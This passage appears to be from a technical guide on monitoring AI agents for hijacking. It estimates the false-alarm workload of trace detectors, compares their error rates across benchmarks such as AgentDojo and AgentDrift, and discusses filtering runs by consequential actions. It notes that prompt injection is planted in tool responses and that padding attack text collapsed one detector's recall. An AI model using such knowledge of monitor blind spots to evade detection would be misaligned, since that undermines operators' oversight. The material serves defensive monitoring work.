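Since most makers publish no rates, a buyer can only estimate the workload from research. Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 contain a consequential deviation. Zavrak reports a recall of 0.769 and a false-positive rate of 0.107 for a graph network that reads the content of tool calls, and 0.927 and 0.071 for boosted decision trees. The expected numbers of alarms per day are:

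| Detector | True alarms | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network | 10 × 0.769 ≈ 8 | 9,990 × 0.107 ≈ 1,069 |
| Boosted trees | 10 × 0.927 ≈ 9 | 9,990 × 0.071 ≈ 709 |

At five minutes per review, checking the graph network's alarms would take about 90 hours a day, and checking the trees' alarms would take about 60. Checking the trees' alarms would still find far more bad runs than reading the same number of runs at random, which would find less than one a day. But for half of the trees' alarms to be real at the same recall, their false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

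### Error rates outside the benchmark

These rates may not hold in deployment. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of trace detectors. In those that tested on both normal and bad runs, between 16% and 86% of the runs were bad, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic runs. One of them, a logistic regression on tool counts and general features such as run length, had an AUROC of 0.879. But if one run in a thousand is bad, as in the example above, only 0.4% of the runs it flagged would be bad.

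The regression's false-positive rate was 11.8% on ordinary runs but 38.7% on "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. A shop with many unusual but honest customers would therefore have a higher false-positive rate than one measured on a benchmark of routine requests.

When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names at test time, as if every tool were new, the regression's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and that of a recurrent network that reads the sequence of tools rose from 4.5% to 74%. Training the network with some tool names randomly hidden kept its rate between 5% and 7%, so training a detector this way makes sense for an operator who expects to add tools.

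None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in tool responses. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them, which used the words in the trace, reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. It had apparently learned to recognise the planted text, because five fixed phrases occurred in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in no normal ones.

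AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, transferred much better. It contains the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and instructs a language model to judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. It includes tool names and arguments but not tool responses. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the language model, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.934. Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may be optimistic.

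AlignmentCheck and Zavrak's boosted trees were tested on different datasets, and the table applies their rates to the same 10,000 runs. Zavrak trained the trees separately for each dataset, while AlignmentCheck needed no training.

| Detector | Dataset | Recall | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | RAS-Eval | 0.927 | 0.071 | 9 | 709 |
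| Boosted trees | ATBench | 0.643 | 0.274 | 6 | 2,737 |
| AlignmentCheck | AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 9 | 380 |
| AlignmentCheck | AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 9 | 3,127 |

AlignmentCheck's false-positive rate is about eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo, although the prompt and the model are the same. Operators can measure a detector's false-positive rate fairly easily by running it on a few hundred of their own normal runs. Recall is harder to measure because doing so requires bad runs.

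Recall may also fall when an attacker adapts. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the malicious text in each attacked AgentDrift run. The regression had learned to associate short tool responses with attacks, and its recall dropped from 77% to 3%. They didn't test whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

### Reviewing only runs with consequential actions

A monitor can reduce reviewers' workload by sending a run to a person only if it has a high novelty score and contains an action that could do harm, such as moving money, changing an account or sending data outside the company.

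In *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, Levine, Lejeail and Mooney describe how the monitoring company Datadog monitors its own agents. They treat an unusual sequence of events as a lead to investigate, because it doesn't show on its own that the agent crossed a security boundary. They rank tool calls by potential effect, so an agent that reads public documentation needs less control than one that changes infrastructure. One of their alarms goes off only when a prompt looks like an attempt to extract data and a tool response in the same session contains sensitive data. They count only credentials and certain personal data as sensitive, because ordinary email addresses occur in routine work. They give no error rates.

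Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily runs contain an action on the operator's list, including 9 of the 10 bad runs. The tenth does its damage through an action that nobody listed. If the detector's error rates are the same within this group, the expected numbers of alarms are:

| Detector | All runs | Only runs with a listed action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network | 8 true, 1,069 false | 7 true, 106 false |
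| Boosted trees | 9 true, 709 false | 8 true, 70 false |

The trees cut review work from about 60 hours a day to between six and seven, but they miss about one deviation. The assumption of equal error rates is probably too favorable, because runs that move money may look more like attacks than runs that only answer questions do. But even if the false-positive rate doubled within the group, the trees would raise only about 141 false alarms.

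The benefit depends on how many normal runs contain a listed action. The refund agent issues a refund in every normal run, so a filter on `issue_refund` would remove almost nothing. The operator would need to filter on the arguments instead, such as refunds to an account other than the card used for the order. If one run in 200 contains such a refund, that leaves 50 runs a day, which take about four hours to read. The novelty score is then useful mainly for deciding which of the 50 to read first.

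Such a narrow filter would miss variant 4, in which the agent pays the right card without checking the policy, so that case needs its own rule. A list of actions also can't detect harm caused by inaction, as when an agent closes a request without paying a refund that is due.

A small random sample of the runs outside the filter can reveal harmful actions missing from the list. If 1% of those runs contain such an action, a person who reads 20 sampled runs a day has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within 15 days.
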